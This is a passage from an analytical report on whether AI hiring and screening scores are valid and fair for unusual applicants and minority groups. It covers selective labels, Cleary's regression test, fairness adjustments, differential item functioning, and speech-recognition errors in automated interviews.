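None of this shows that scores fail for unusual people. High overall validity is compatible with scores being valid or invalid for them. A work sample, for example, might be as informative about the former nurse as about anyone else, since it directly tests whether she can write a working program.

### Rejected applicants have no outcomes

The arithmetic above assumed that unusual people are as common among employees as among applicants. They will be less common if a screening model gives them low scores. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applicants have long career gaps and the model rejects all of them. A validity study of employees then includes none of the 30, so its result won't be lower even if the model predicts their performance badly.

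The correction for range restriction then makes the evidence look even stronger. It assumes that scores and performance have the same straight-line relationship below the cut-off as above it, with the same scatter around the line. That may be reasonable for ordinary applicants who narrowly failed. For the 30, the assumption is an extrapolation, like the one that gave the woman with the three-year gap her score of 0.30.

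Computer scientists call the underlying problem selective labels, because the "label", or outcome, exists only for the people selected. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) had this problem with a firm's records of résumé screening. The researchers had demographic data on every applicant, but data on offers and hires only for those the firm had interviewed.

The gap can become permanent when a model keeps learning from its own decisions. Chien, Roberts and Ustun call this censoring and demonstrate it in simulations in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023). In one simulation, a group makes up 15% of the population, but the initial training data include none of its successful members. The model rejects the whole group, so it gets no new data on the group's outcomes and keeps rejecting the group after every retraining.

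The usual performance check did not reveal the problem. Chien and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random successful person above a random unsuccessful one (0.5 is guessing). On the data the system had collected, the censoring model scored slightly higher than a model that started with representative data (0.811 versus 0.795). On the full population, it scored lower (0.660 versus 0.756).

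Bad labels can have the same effect. In another of their examples, 70 of 100 people in a group would succeed, but the records wrongly list 40% of those successes as failures. Only 42 appear successful, so a model that predicts the more common outcome rejects everyone from that group. In hiring, a supervisor who underrates good employees from an unfamiliar background could cause this error, and later supervisors couldn't correct it because similar applicants would never be hired.

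Censoring is sometimes correct, because some rejected applicants would have done badly. But Chien and colleagues stress that the system can't distinguish them from those who would have done well. An employer could find out by trying out some applicants for whom the model's predictions are uncertain. A general language model with no access to the firm's records avoids the feedback loop, but an employer who checks its ratings against performance still lacks outcomes for rejected applicants.

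### How well learned scores predict performance

In 2023, Sackett and colleagues were still waiting for enough evidence on AI-based methods to compare them with older methods. Some has since appeared, mostly on interviews and written answers.

In *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, Liff, Mondragon and colleagues tested models that score transcripts of recorded interviews. Four of the five authors work for HireVue, which sells such interviews. They trained the models to reproduce trained raters' judgements of 15 competencies, such as problem solving, and the models' scores correlated 0.66 with those judgements. They then compared scores with job performance for 1,124 people at five organisations. The correlations ranged from 0.20 for maintenance workers to 0.27 for call-centre staff, with an uncorrected average of 0.24. The comparable figure for structured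 interviews scored by people is 0.32.

These results give some support to the idea that validity carries over between employers. With about 225 people per organisation, sampling error alone would make validity vary between organisations with an SD of about 0.06, which is more than the researchers found. But the results cover only five samples from one vendor, and a group making up 3% of them would have about 34 members, or seven per organisation. The models are also ridge regressions whose inputs include whether an applicant used particular words, so the ridge penalty may make scores too low for applicants who describe good work in unusual words.

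Campion (2025) reviews nearly 20 studies in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* and is more enthusiastic, concluding that learned scores predict performance at least as well as existing procedures. Campion puts their validity near that of mental ability tests, at about 0.20 uncorrected and 0.40 corrected. The uncorrected figure fits Liff and colleagues' results, but the corrected figure comes from a 2007 article and looks high after the Sackett revision. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.60, correcting for unreliability raises an observed 0.20 to 0.26, and reaching 0.40 also requires a range restriction correction with a U of about 1.6.

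One study Campion relies on, *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection*, presents six systems that organisations use. It found that models could score written and spoken answers as accurately as human judges, often with improved validity.

It is harder to say which models a pooled validity figure for "machine learning" would apply to. Cognitive tests from different publishers measure roughly the same ability, so evidence about one bears on another. A model trained on one firm's staff may share only its technique with another firm's model. Tippins and colleagues explain that developers usually check such a model on employees held out of training, for example a random 20%. This guards against fitting noise, but the held-out employees come from the same firm and passed the same selection, so the check doesn't show whether the model works for a new employer or for the people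 the firm turned away.

On behalf of SIOP, Tippins warned the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that a model trained on current staff may apply to only a limited segment of applicants if the two groups differ (*Testimony of Nancy T. Tippins*). Some systems also update themselves whenever new data arrive, so two applicants may receive scores from different versions, each of which needs its own evidence of validity.

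Much of the research on other kinds of learned score does not test whether the scores predict job performance. In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues trained models to judge personality from mock interviews and tested them within and across three samples totalling 1,073 people. SIOP's *Research brief of Hickman et al.'s (2022) Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* reports some evidence of validity for models trained on observers' ratings of personality. In *Convergent Validity of Game-Based Assessment*, Fadillah, Hidayat and Santoso (2025) pooled studies of how well scores from game-based tests agree with other measures of the same traits. Such agreement is useful, but a game whose scores matched those of a personality questionnaire perfectly would predict job performance no better than the questionnaire does.

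There is even less evidence of this kind for language models that rate résumés. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, had no outcomes to check against, so they constructed pairs of résumés with a known right answer. They started from 186 real job advertisements, wrote résumés that met the requirements, then added or removed qualifications to make better or worse versions. They asked nine models to choose between the candidates in each pair. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 96% of pairs, while many models fell below 95%. Larger and newer models did better, and current models are newer than those tested. Given two equally qualified candidates, models often chose one instead of declaring a tie.

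A model that fails this test is clearly unfit to screen applicants, but passing is little evidence of how well it judges unusual ones. In each of the test's unequal pairs, one candidate has everything the other has and something more. The former nurse has less programming experience than her rivals but more hospital experience, and the test has no rule for who should rank higher.

Real outcomes can also contradict a seemingly sensible reading of a résumé. *Decision Traces* (2026) linked screening data to later results for insurance agents and found that the keywords screening software used as signs of experience were "anti-predictive": applicants with more of them tended to do worse. The finding covers only one occupation, but the table's figure of 0.07 for years of experience makes it less surprising.

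Some screening models measure how closely an applicant resembles employees the firm considers good, rather than predicting an outcome. Tippins cautioned employers not to read such scores as predictions of performance without further evidence. Unusual applicants have particular reason to worry, because anyone unlike those employees will score low, including someone who would do the job well in a different way.

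## Do scores predict too low or too high for some groups?

A score can have high overall validity and still predict too low for a particular group. If a firm can name the group and has hired enough of its members, it can compare their predicted performance with their actual performance. Psychologists call a systematic gap "differential prediction" or "predictive bias."

### Cleary's test

By the standard definition, a test is biased for members of a subgroup if it makes "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for them. The definition comes from *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966), a study of college admissions that psychologists usually cite in its journal version (Cleary, 1968). It compared Black and White students at three racially integrated colleges and found no significant difference between the groups at two of them.

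Her method is now called moderated regression, because group membership may change ("moderate") the relationship between score and performance:

performance = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × (score × group)

"Group" is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The intercept difference, b₂, is the distance between the two groups' lines at a score of zero, and the slope difference, b₃, is how much steeper or flatter the group's line is. If both are zero, the two groups have the same line.

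In a hypothetical firm, 10% of staff belong to group B. Scores and performance are measured in standard deviations (SDs), and both groups have the same average score and spread. Performance averages 0.30 × score for other staff and −0.20 + 0.30 × score for group B, which is an intercept difference. A single line fitted to everyone is −0.02 + 0.30 × score, which is 0.18 SD too high for group B at every score. If group B's intercept were +0.20 instead, the common line would be 0.18 SD too low for them, and the firm would reject some people who would have done better than others it hired.

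Now suppose the intercepts are equal but group B's slope is only 0.10. The common line becomes 0.28 × score. Group B members who score +2 are predicted to perform at 0.56 but average 0.20, and those who score −2 are predicted to perform at −0.56 but average −0.20. These errors cancel out across the group, so they show up only in the slope term. A test with more random error for one group, as in Aigner and Cain's model, produces this pattern.

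If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, people with equal scores perform equally well on average, regardless of group. The predictions are then calibrated within each group, as long as the true relationship is a straight line. If the relationship curves, predictions can pass Cleary's test and still be wrong for a group's highest or lowest scorers.

Calibration is only one standard of fairness. Another requires equally good workers to have equal chances of passing, and a calibrated score can fail it when the test measures one group poorly. Meade and Tonidandel (2015), in *Final Thoughts on Measurement Bias and Differential Prediction*, urged psychologists to think more about the idea of fairness implicit in Cleary's model.

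### The dispute over ability tests

For forty years, studies of ability tests rarely found slope differences between groups. Where they found intercept differences, the tests usually predicted too high for minority groups. Researchers reported this pattern for Black and Hispanic Americans, ethnic minorities in the Netherlands, immigrants in Israel, and Black South Africans.

Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010), in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, argued that the usual method could have produced this consensus even if it were wrong. Their first complaint was that studies had low statistical power, meaning a small chance of detecting a difference that really exists. In the example above, a study of 400 staff would include 40 members of group B and have about a 23% chance of detecting either difference. Published validation studies were usually smaller, with median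 samples of about 70 to 110 in the reviews Aguinis and colleagues cite.

Even a very large study can have little power to detect a difference in slopes. Rotundo and Sackett (1999) compared 17,020 White and 1,212 Black workers and found no slope difference. The validity coefficients were 0.15 and 0.10, and Aguinis and colleagues calculated that the study had only a 10% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. An 80% chance would have required about 90,000 White and 32,000 Black workers, as well as much more reliable ratings. In a second comparison, with 6,296 Black workers, the chance was 5%, but the coefficients differed by only 0.01. Aguinis and colleagues argued that even small differences can cause many wrong decisions. This is true where a test has low validity, because its predictions lie so close together that a slight shift in the regression line moves many people across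 a cut-off.

Their second complaint was that the method finds intercept differences too easily. Suppose performance averages 0.5 × true ability in both groups, and the second group's mean ability is 1 SD lower. If the test has a reliability of 0.8, random error flattens both slopes to 0.4. Each line still passes through its group's average test score and average performance, which are 0 and 0 for the first group and −1 and −0.5 for the second. The first line's intercept is therefore 0 and the second's is −0.1, so the test appears to overpredict the second group's performance even though ability relates to performance in the same way in both groups.

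With similar figures, and a minority group making up 20% of the sample, Aguinis and colleagues calculated that a study of 250 people would find a spurious intercept difference 12% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. A study of 1,500 people would find one 46% of the time. Larger samples make the problem worse because they make the small gap easier to detect.

If the question is whether ability predicts performance equally well in both groups, the gap is an artefact of measurement error. But an employer sees only test scores, and predictions from those scores would still be about 0.1 too high for the second group relative to the first.

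Researchers defended the old consensus in several replies. Mattern and Patterson (2013), in *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions*, used records of more than 475,000 American students and found that admissions measures consistently overpredicted Black students' grades. Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, took the criticisms into account and still concluded that ability tests overpredict African Americans' job performance.

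The evidence on Hispanic applicants is less settled. Berry and colleagues concluded in 2020 that ability tests would often underpredict their performance. Berry then co-wrote a reanalysis, *Challenging conclusions about predictive bias* (2021), which found that the tests overpredicted it by 0.04 to 0.20 SD. The two studies differed partly in how they corrected for range restriction.

*Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* (Aguinis and Culpepper, 2024) reanalyzed the college records, comparing three models for each college and year: one regression line for everyone, separate intercepts for each group, and separate intercepts and slopes. The third model fitted best in all 247 comparisons of Black and White students and all 264 of Latino and White students, even after a penalty for its extra terms. This shows that the lines differ, though the differences may be small. It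 is surprising that every comparison favored the third model, because the samples averaged only about 120 Black students each, and by the 2010 argument many should have been too small to reveal a slope difference.

The evidence that ability tests overpredict Black Americans' average job performance is fairly strong, but it is still unclear whether the slope relating scores to performance differs between groups. Because this evidence is about ability tests and ethnic groups, it gives little indication of whether a résumé model underpredicts the performance of people returning from long illness.

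### When the criterion is biased

Cleary's test treats the criterion as the truth, so a prejudiced supervisor's ratings can hide a bias in the score.

Suppose performance averages 0.30 × ability in every group, but difficult vocabulary in a test lowers group B's scores by 1 SD. A member of group B with an ability of +1 then scores 0, so her predicted performance is 0, though she performs at 0.30. If her supervisor takes 0.30 off the ratings of everyone in group B, her rating is 0, as predicted. The regression shows no differential prediction, because the two biases cancel out.

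If a more prejudiced supervisor takes 0.50 off her rating, it falls to −0.20, and the test appears to *over*predict for group B. The firm might then conclude that the test favours group B when it actually harms them.

Some of the overprediction in the older studies could have arisen this way. Researchers can check this by replacing ratings with a more objective measure. *Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures* compared the ability test scores of 972 employees of a garment manufacturer with objective measures of their performance. Ability predicted performance better for Black employees than for White ones, and a common cut-off would have underpredicted performance for Black applicants. This is the opposite of the usual result, but it comes from only one company, and objective measures can have faults too, for example if some workers get worse machines.

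The problem is worse for a screening model trained on such ratings, because the same ratings are used both to build the model and to check it. A model that perfectly reproduced the supervisor's prejudice would pass Cleary's test.

### Adjusting a model to narrow group differences

Developers often try to make a model's selection rates more equal. *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports three investigations of ways to do this.

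The first concerns "fairness-aware" models. During training, the algorithm knows each person's group and incurs a penalty if the impact ratio falls below a chosen level. (The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group.) When the finished model scores applicants, it does not know their group. Zhang and colleagues proved that the best possible ranking under such a constraint has the form

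adjusted score = expected performance + k × probability of belonging to the minority group

where both parts are estimates from the applicant's other data, and a stricter constraint requires a larger k. In effect, the model guesses who belongs to the minority and gives them a bonus. The bonus is larger on average for real members, but it does not improve their work. Even if every input is free of differential prediction, the adjusted score will therefore have some, usually in the form of overprediction for the minority.

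Guessing group membership can also hurt some members of the minority that the adjustment is meant to help. Suppose k is 0.5 and two applicants compete for the last place. The first is Black and has an expected performance of 0.60, but her data resemble those of White applicants, so the model puts her probability of belonging to the minority at 0.10. Her adjusted score is 0.65. The second has an expected performance of 0.45 and a probability of 0.60, and gets the place with an adjusted score of 0.75, but may not belong to the minority at all. If the minority has lower average scores, the members who resemble the majority, and are therefore unusual within their own group, tend to be its strongest candidates.

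To see how often differential prediction arises, Zhang and colleagues simulated White and Black applicants with scores on five common selection measures, including an ability test and a structured interview. They varied the algorithm, the required impact ratio, the share of applicants selected, the amount of training data and the size of the group differences across 4,320 runs. Differential prediction was significant by Cleary's method in 90% of the runs, with a significant intercept difference in 83% and a slope difference in 11%. The effect grew with stricter constraints and lower selection rates, while more training data made little difference.

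In one set of simulations, raising the required impact ratio from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered validity from 0.48 to 0.37. At ratios of 0.7 and above, the adjusted model rejected more than 20% of the minority applicants whom an unadjusted model would have selected. Records from entry-level hiring at a Fortune 500 company also showed differential prediction after adjustment, but less of it. The groups' average performance there differed by only 0.11 SD.

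The second investigation changed the training data instead. It used questionnaires and interview transcripts from 2,501 applicants for service jobs. The employer had passed 60% of the White applicants, 46% of the Black applicants and 37% of the Hispanic applicants. The researchers added copies of successful Black and Hispanic applicants, or artificial cases resembling them, until the groups' pass rates in the training data were equal or reversed. They trained 9,702 models in all.

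Equalising the pass rates had little effect. For the most accurate model, it raised the Black–White impact ratio from 0.72 to 0.75 and the Hispanic–White ratio from 0.61 to 0.65, while accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.3%. Accuracy here means agreement with the employer's past decisions, so the drop is not necessarily a loss if those decisions were unfair. The study had no data on job performance, so it could not test for differential prediction. Copying is also unlikely to help with very rare people, because fifty copies of one former nurse's record give her more weight in training but add no information about other former nurses.

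In the third investigation, the researchers built an online tool for choosing how much weight to give each selection measure. It balances up to three goals, such as performance, retention and the impact ratio. The tool lists the combinations of weights for which no goal can improve without another getting worse, and the employer chooses among them. These weights can work less well for new applicants. In earlier research on two goals, weights based on 500 people gave an impact ratio as much as 0.08 lower in a new sample.

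Zhang and colleagues conclude that machine learning probably can't eliminate group differences in selection but may bring small improvements.

### The case for adjusting

Hickman, Huynh and colleagues (2024), in *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go*, reviewed 328 articles on reducing bias in models and are more favourable to adjustment. They recommend balancing validity and group differences during training, which they say can often narrow the differences without much loss of validity. They also recommend the copying method because it needs few resources and reduces accuracy only slightly. They advise against methods that use an applicant's group during scoring, such as separate cut-offs, because these are probably illegal in American and European hiring.

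They accept that adjustment can create differential prediction, and a formula they cite shows when it does. For two groups, measured in SDs,

overprediction of the lower-scoring group ≈ performance gap − validity × score gap

With a performance gap of 0.30, a validity of 0.30 and a score gap of 1.0, the formula gives zero bias. Halving the score gap creates an overprediction of 0.15. But if the score gap starts at 1.5, the test *under*predicts by 0.15, and narrowing the gap to 1.0 removes the bias. Zhang and colleagues' proof that adjustment "must" create bias therefore applies only to models that were unbiased before the adjustment. They also limit the proof to nonlinear models. But the formula does not depend on the type of model, so changing the weights in a linear model seems to involve the same trade-off.

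The two sides disagree mainly about how to interpret the performance gap. If the ratings are accurate, adjustment makes predictions worse and harms some strong minority candidates. If prejudice lowered the ratings, the true gap is smaller than the recorded one, and an adjusted score may be more accurate even though it fails Cleary's test. Hickman and colleagues add that accurate ratings can still reflect unequal schooling and opportunity, which is an argument about justice rather than prediction. They suspect that most organisations would rather reduce group differences than avoid differential prediction, since no statute addresses the latter.

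### Groups too small to test

All of these methods require someone to name a group and record who belongs to it, and the firm must have hired and rated enough of its members. To have an 80% chance of detecting the differences in the group B example, a firm would need about 200 rated employees from the group, however many others it employs. With only two Deaf employees, a regression line fitted to their results would pass exactly through both, so the fit can't show whether the line would hold for a third.

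Combining small groups can hide errors. If a model predicts 0.3 SD too low for fifty dyslexic employees and 0.3 SD too high for fifty with another disability, the intercept difference for "disabled employees" is zero. Hickman and colleagues describe a measure that would help somewhat. It compares how much the size of the errors varies within each group, which can reveal a few very large errors behind a good average. But it still requires outcomes, and the firm has none for people with gaps of three years or more because it has never hired any. The group variable for them would be zero for every employee in its records, so the regression could not estimate b₂ or b₃.

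## Does the same input mean the same thing for everyone?

Cleary's test needs records of job performance, so it cannot cover people whom the firm rejected. Another psychometric method needs only applicants' answers, so it can cover everyone who took the screening test, including those who failed it. It compares people from different groups who are equal on the trait the test measures, and checks whether they are equally likely to give a particular answer. If they aren't, the question shows differential item functioning (DIF).

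### Matching people before comparing them

Suppose 400 applicants without dyslexia and 100 with it take a numerical test, and one question comes in a long paragraph. An analyst sorts everyone into two bands by total score and compares the answers within each band. (Real analyses use many narrow bands, often one for each score.)

| Score band | Group | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
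| Lower | Not dyslexic | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Lower | Dyslexic | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| Higher | Not dyslexic | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Higher | Dyslexic | 56 | 28 | 67% |

In the lower band, the odds of a right answer are 80 to 120 for the first group and 4 to 12 for the second, so they are twice as good for the first. In the higher band they are again twice as good. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands into a single odds ratio:

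α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

In each band, A and B are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the comparison group, C and D are the same counts for the group under study, and N is the total number of people. Here α = (80 × 12/216 + 160 × 28/284) / (120 × 4/216 + 40 × 56/284) = 20.2/10.1 = 2.

Yet exactly 60% of each group answered the question correctly. The averages match because the dyslexic applicants in this sample are better at arithmetic, with 84% of them in the higher band, compared with half of the others. A group can also do worse on a question without any DIF, if fewer of its members have the skill but people with equal skill are equally likely to get it right.

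The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test maker, converts the ratio to its own scale:

MH D-DIF = −2.35 × ln(α)

A negative value means that the question is harder for the group under study. ETS puts a question in category A (negligible) if the absolute value is below 1 or the value does not differ significantly from zero. Category C (large) requires an absolute value of at least 1.5 that is also significantly greater than 1, and category B covers everything else. The paragraph question has a value of −1.63 with a standard error of 0.61. This is large enough for C, but its absolute value is not significantly greater than 1, so the question falls in B. If the percentages stayed the same, the analyst would need about 260 dyslexic applicants and 1,040 others to put the question in C.

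A second method is logistic regression:

log odds of a right answer = b₀ + b₁ × total score + b₂ × group + b₃ × (total score × group)

This has the same form as Cleary's regression, but it predicts an answer instead of job performance. In the example, b₂ is −0.69, the logarithm of one half, and b₃ is zero, so the disadvantage is the same at every score. If b₃ is not zero, the question might favour one group among weak candidates and the other among strong ones. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio can miss this because the two effects cancel.

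Item response theory, a third approach, replaces the total score with an estimate of the underlying trait, θ:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, the value of θ at which half of people answer correctly, and a is how sharply the question separates people above that point from people below it. DIF means that a or b differs between groups. If a is 1.4 and the paragraph question has a difficulty of 0 for most people but 0.5 for dyslexic people, then at θ = 0.5 a dyslexic person has a 50% chance of answering correctly, compared with 67% for most people.

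Psychologists call the absence of such differences measurement invariance. For a continuous measure, such as seconds of silence in an interview, they usually write

observed value = intercept + loading × trait + error

and test invariance in steps. First they check that the same measures reflect the same trait in each group, then that the loadings are equal, then that the intercepts are. If only the intercepts differ, equally able people in one group pause longer, and a comparison of average pauses misrepresents their ability.

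### When the matching score is also wrong

Suppose that every question in the numerical test is written as a long paragraph, which makes each one harder for dyslexic applicants to the same degree. Their total scores then fall along with their scores on each question. An analyst who matches people on the total compares dyslexic applicants with others who are weaker at arithmetic, and finds no DIF. The method detects only questions that work differently from the rest of the test, so it misses a fault that all the questions share.

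Analysts therefore need anchor items, which are questions they can trust to work equally well for both groups. They often drop the questions that show DIF from the total and match people again, which works if there are only a few such questions. Choosing anchors automatically is hard. *Analytic Selection of a Valid Subtest for DIF Analysis* evaluated a program that picks the matching questions and found it "less-than-effective" in simulations.

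DIF flags can also arise by chance. In a 40-question test with no faulty questions, testing each question at the 5% significance level will flag two on average. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* notes that when only about 5% of the questions in a real test are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags may be false. A stricter threshold would remove some false flags, but it would also miss some faulty questions.

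### Treating a model's inputs as test questions

An analyst can check each feature of a screening model the way they would check a test question, by seeing whether it differs between groups of people who are equal in the trait it is meant to measure. People who stutter probably pause for longer than others who explain things equally well, and people with a hand impairment probably react more slowly in a computer game than other workers who are equally careful. A model that has learned to treat long pauses as a sign of uncertainty, or slow reactions as a sign of inattention, will lower their scores because of the stutter or the impairment.

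The analogy is weaker for a career gap. DIF theory assumes that the trait produces the answer, as skill at arithmetic produces right answers, but being good at coordinating deliveries does not cause or prevent a three-year illness. If people who have been ill have longer gaps than equally capable colleagues, a gap is weaker evidence of their ability than of other people's. The model may then predict their performance badly, depending on how it uses the gap, and this can be checked only by comparing its predictions with how they actually perform.

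The harder problem is choosing what to match people on when the score itself is suspect. The model's own score includes the suspect feature. Leaving that feature out helps only if the others are sound, and a bad transcript distorts every feature based on words. Trained raters can judge the same interview without using the model, but they may also mark people down for a stutter. A written work sample avoids speech but measures something narrower than the interview. Supervisors' ratings exist only for people who were hired. An analyst has to choose a flawed standard and defend it, and the case for DIF is stronger if two standards with different flaws both show it.

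### A framework for bias in learned measures

In *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias*, Tay, Woo and colleagues define measurement bias relative to the score that the model learned to reproduce, such as interviewers' ratings. Computer scientists call this score the ground truth, but Tay and colleagues stress that it is a fallible measurement like any other. A model has measurement bias if it gives different scores to people from different groups who have the same ground truth, or if its scores are less accurate for one group.

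The framework includes four tests. The first compares the scores of people from each group who have the same rating. It must be repeated at several rating levels, with enough people at each, because a gap at one level may disappear or reverse at another. The second compares whole groups whose ratings have the same average and spread, but errors in opposite directions may cancel out. The third compares the model's accuracy in each group. It requires no matching, but a group whose ratings vary little will show a lower correlation even if the model works equally well for it. The fourth uses regression to check whether one line relates ratings to scores in both groups.

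These tests can contradict Cleary's, which compares people with equal scores instead of people with equal ratings. Suppose a model's scores correlate 0.66 with raters' judgements within each of two groups, the overall figure in Liff and colleagues' study of HireVue interviews, and the groups' average ratings differ by 0.5 SD. If the scores are calibrated within each group, people with the same rating will get average scores that differ between the groups by

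(1 − 0.66²) × 0.5 = 0.28 SD

The model would pass Cleary's test, with ratings as the criterion, but fail the framework's test. No adjustment could make it pass both tests unless the groups had equal average ratings or the model predicted ratings perfectly. Tay and colleagues focus on groups with equal ratings, where the tests do not conflict.

They also identify sources of bias, four of them in the data. For an automated interview, the raters whose scores serve as ground truth may score people with a foreign accent lower. The setting may affect how a quality shows, so that someone who is outgoing among colleagues is stiff in front of a webcam. Equally friendly people may behave differently; women, for example, tend to smile and nod more than men in interviews. Finally, software may turn the same behaviour into different numbers, for example when a slow internet connection breaks up the sound.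 These errors can accumulate. If a speech recogniser garbles a dialect, a second model may misjudge the tone of the garbled text, and a third may infer the speaker's personality from that misjudged tone.

The other two sources arise in training. A designer might use different features for different groups, or use the same features but weight or transform them differently. Tay and colleagues count both as bias even when the resulting scores are equally accurate, because the groups are then measured with "different yardsticks". This is the most debatable part of the framework, because if a pause means something different for a person who stutters, giving it the same weight for everyone preserves the error, and a different weight might correct it. Tay and colleagues accept that this argument has merit and ask designers to justify any such difference. Dropping pauses from the model would avoid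 the dispute, but it would also lose whatever they reveal about other applicants.

### From speech to transcript

In automated interviews, we can follow an error from one stage to the next. HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement Summary* (2022) describes a system that converts a recording to text, the text to numbers, and the numbers to a score for each competency. HireVue trained the system on more than 125,000 ratings that its interviewers gave to over 30,000 answers. An outside service, Rev.ai, produces the transcripts.

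Engineers measure the accuracy of transcripts by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. According to HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide*, Rev.ai's rate in English is below 10% on average. The Guardian's *People interviewed by AI for jobs face discrimination risks, Australian study warns* (2025) gives one vendor's figures as under 10% for American speakers and 12% to 22% for people with various non-native accents.

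Independent tests have found larger gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with whichever accent the systems transcribed worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese English. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two sets, and in one of those the newest system's gap was back at the historical average. The study did not include Rev.ai, and older, weaker systems raise the averages, but some of the latest systems still had gaps of 10 points on scripted sentences and 20 on unscripted speech.

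Other results are better. The best systems in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) had error rates of about 5%, by a related measure, when non-native speakers read aloud. But people don't read aloud in interviews. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (2026) puts the best current error rates at around 2% for read speech and 5% to 12% for spontaneous speech.

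The first difficulty with stuttered speech is deciding what counts as a correct transcript. Someone may say "I I want to uhmm go" when they mean "I want to go". Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, ran 11 recognisers on 3,430 clips from interviews with people who stutter and compared the output with both versions. The lowest error rates were 13.9% against the intended words and 17.2% against the words as spoken, achieved by different systems. The system that was best at recording every repetition ranked only fifth at recovering the intended message. An employer interested in the content of an answer would want the intended version, and could choose the wrong recogniser by comparing error rates against the words as spoken.

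The 13.9% error rate can't be compared directly with the rates for fluent speech, because the test had no fluent speakers recorded under the same conditions. It also includes both harmless errors, such as writing "20" for "twenty", and serious ones, such as the best system's transcription of "for uh as long as i was in the workforce" as "for long-standing the workforce". Stretched sounds caused the fewest errors, and repeated word fragments and repetitions of several syllables caused the most.

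How often a person stumbles while speaking poorly predicts how well software will transcribe them. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition performance* (2026) examined 13 speakers, and the software made a fairly average number of errors on the one with the most disfluencies. Repeated or broken-off words were the hardest to transcribe, with 30% to 56% accuracy, but two speakers with similar numbers of them got quite different results.

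The differences between deaf speakers are more extreme. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), participants spoke to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, in their natural voices. Alexa made no recognition errors for half of them, but its error rate was 100% for two and between 0.6% and 31% for the rest. An average error rate would describe almost none of these people. Commands to a voice assistant are shorter and more predictable than interview answers, so an interview transcript would probably be less accurate.

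### From transcript to score

A bad transcript harms an applicant only if it changes the score. Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, tested whether transcription errors bias scores, using two sets of mock video interviews, of 1,014 and 414 people. They produced five transcripts of each interview, one by people and four by software, and trained and tested scoring models on each kind. The commercial software was less accurate for some groups in nearly all the comparisons, which covered second-language speakers, people of colour, and men versus women. But these differences in accuracy did not meaningfully bias the scoring models. Their scores agreed with human judgements about equally well in each group, and the differences between groups' average scores barely changed.

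This is good evidence that moderate transcription errors have little effect on the average score of a large group. A model that adds up evidence from hundreds of words can still work when some are lost, especially if it learned from transcripts with similar errors. However, the study did not cover stuttering or deaf speech, and a group's average could hide very bad transcripts for a few people because they would barely change it.

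A perfect transcript doesn't guarantee a fair score either, since the scoring model may react to wording that has little to do with the job. *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, language models since replaced by newer ones, on anonymised interview transcripts from 100 Indian and 100 British-based job seekers. The Indian transcripts got lower scores for hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling, and a gap remained after the researchers allowed for sentence length, vocabulary and readability. Changing the names in the Indian transcripts to suggest a different gender, caste or region had no significant effect.

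The gap between the two countries is a difference in group averages, which is not enough to show DIF. The Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23 at one university. The British-based participants were native speakers recruited online, half of them aged 30 or over, and may have given better answers because they had more work experience. To separate bias from answer quality, someone would have to compare interviews whose answers received similar independent ratings. Transcription errors may also account for part of the gap, because the researchers used a small version of the Whisper recogniser for all the transcripts.

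*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) comes closer to a DIF test by varying the wording of interview answers. Every language model it tested gave lower ratings to answers with hedging phrases such as "I think". When the answers lacked articles, as the English of many Korean and Eastern European speakers does, about half the models showed no significant bias. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the larger models, showed the strongest bias. For an applicant whose first language has no articles, a missing "the" doesn't indicate how well she would coordinate deliveries, though it might matter in a job that involves writing.

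Errors can also affect the questions that an applicant receives. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, has published the account of an applicant who asked for human captioning in a HireVue interview at Intuit, a software company. She didn't get it and relied on her browser's automatic captions, which were full of errors. Intuit later rejected her and advised her to communicate more concisely. Her account doesn't establish why she was rejected. But if the captions led her to misread a question, her answer would look irrelevant to a human rater too, and even a perfect transcript of her answers would not reveal the cause.

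### Groups too small to match

DIF methods can use all applicants, but like Cleary's test they need a named group that is large enough. If 10 dyslexic applicants had taken the numerical test rather than 100, the standard error for the paragraph question would have been about 1.6. The estimate of −1.63 would then be compatible with anything from a severe disadvantage to a clear advantage. To get a larger group, an employer could combine several years of applicants, provided the test or model stayed the same.

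Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, examines ETS's minimum sample sizes and a statistical approach, empirical Bayes, that can make small samples more usable. It pulls the estimate for each question toward the average for all of them:

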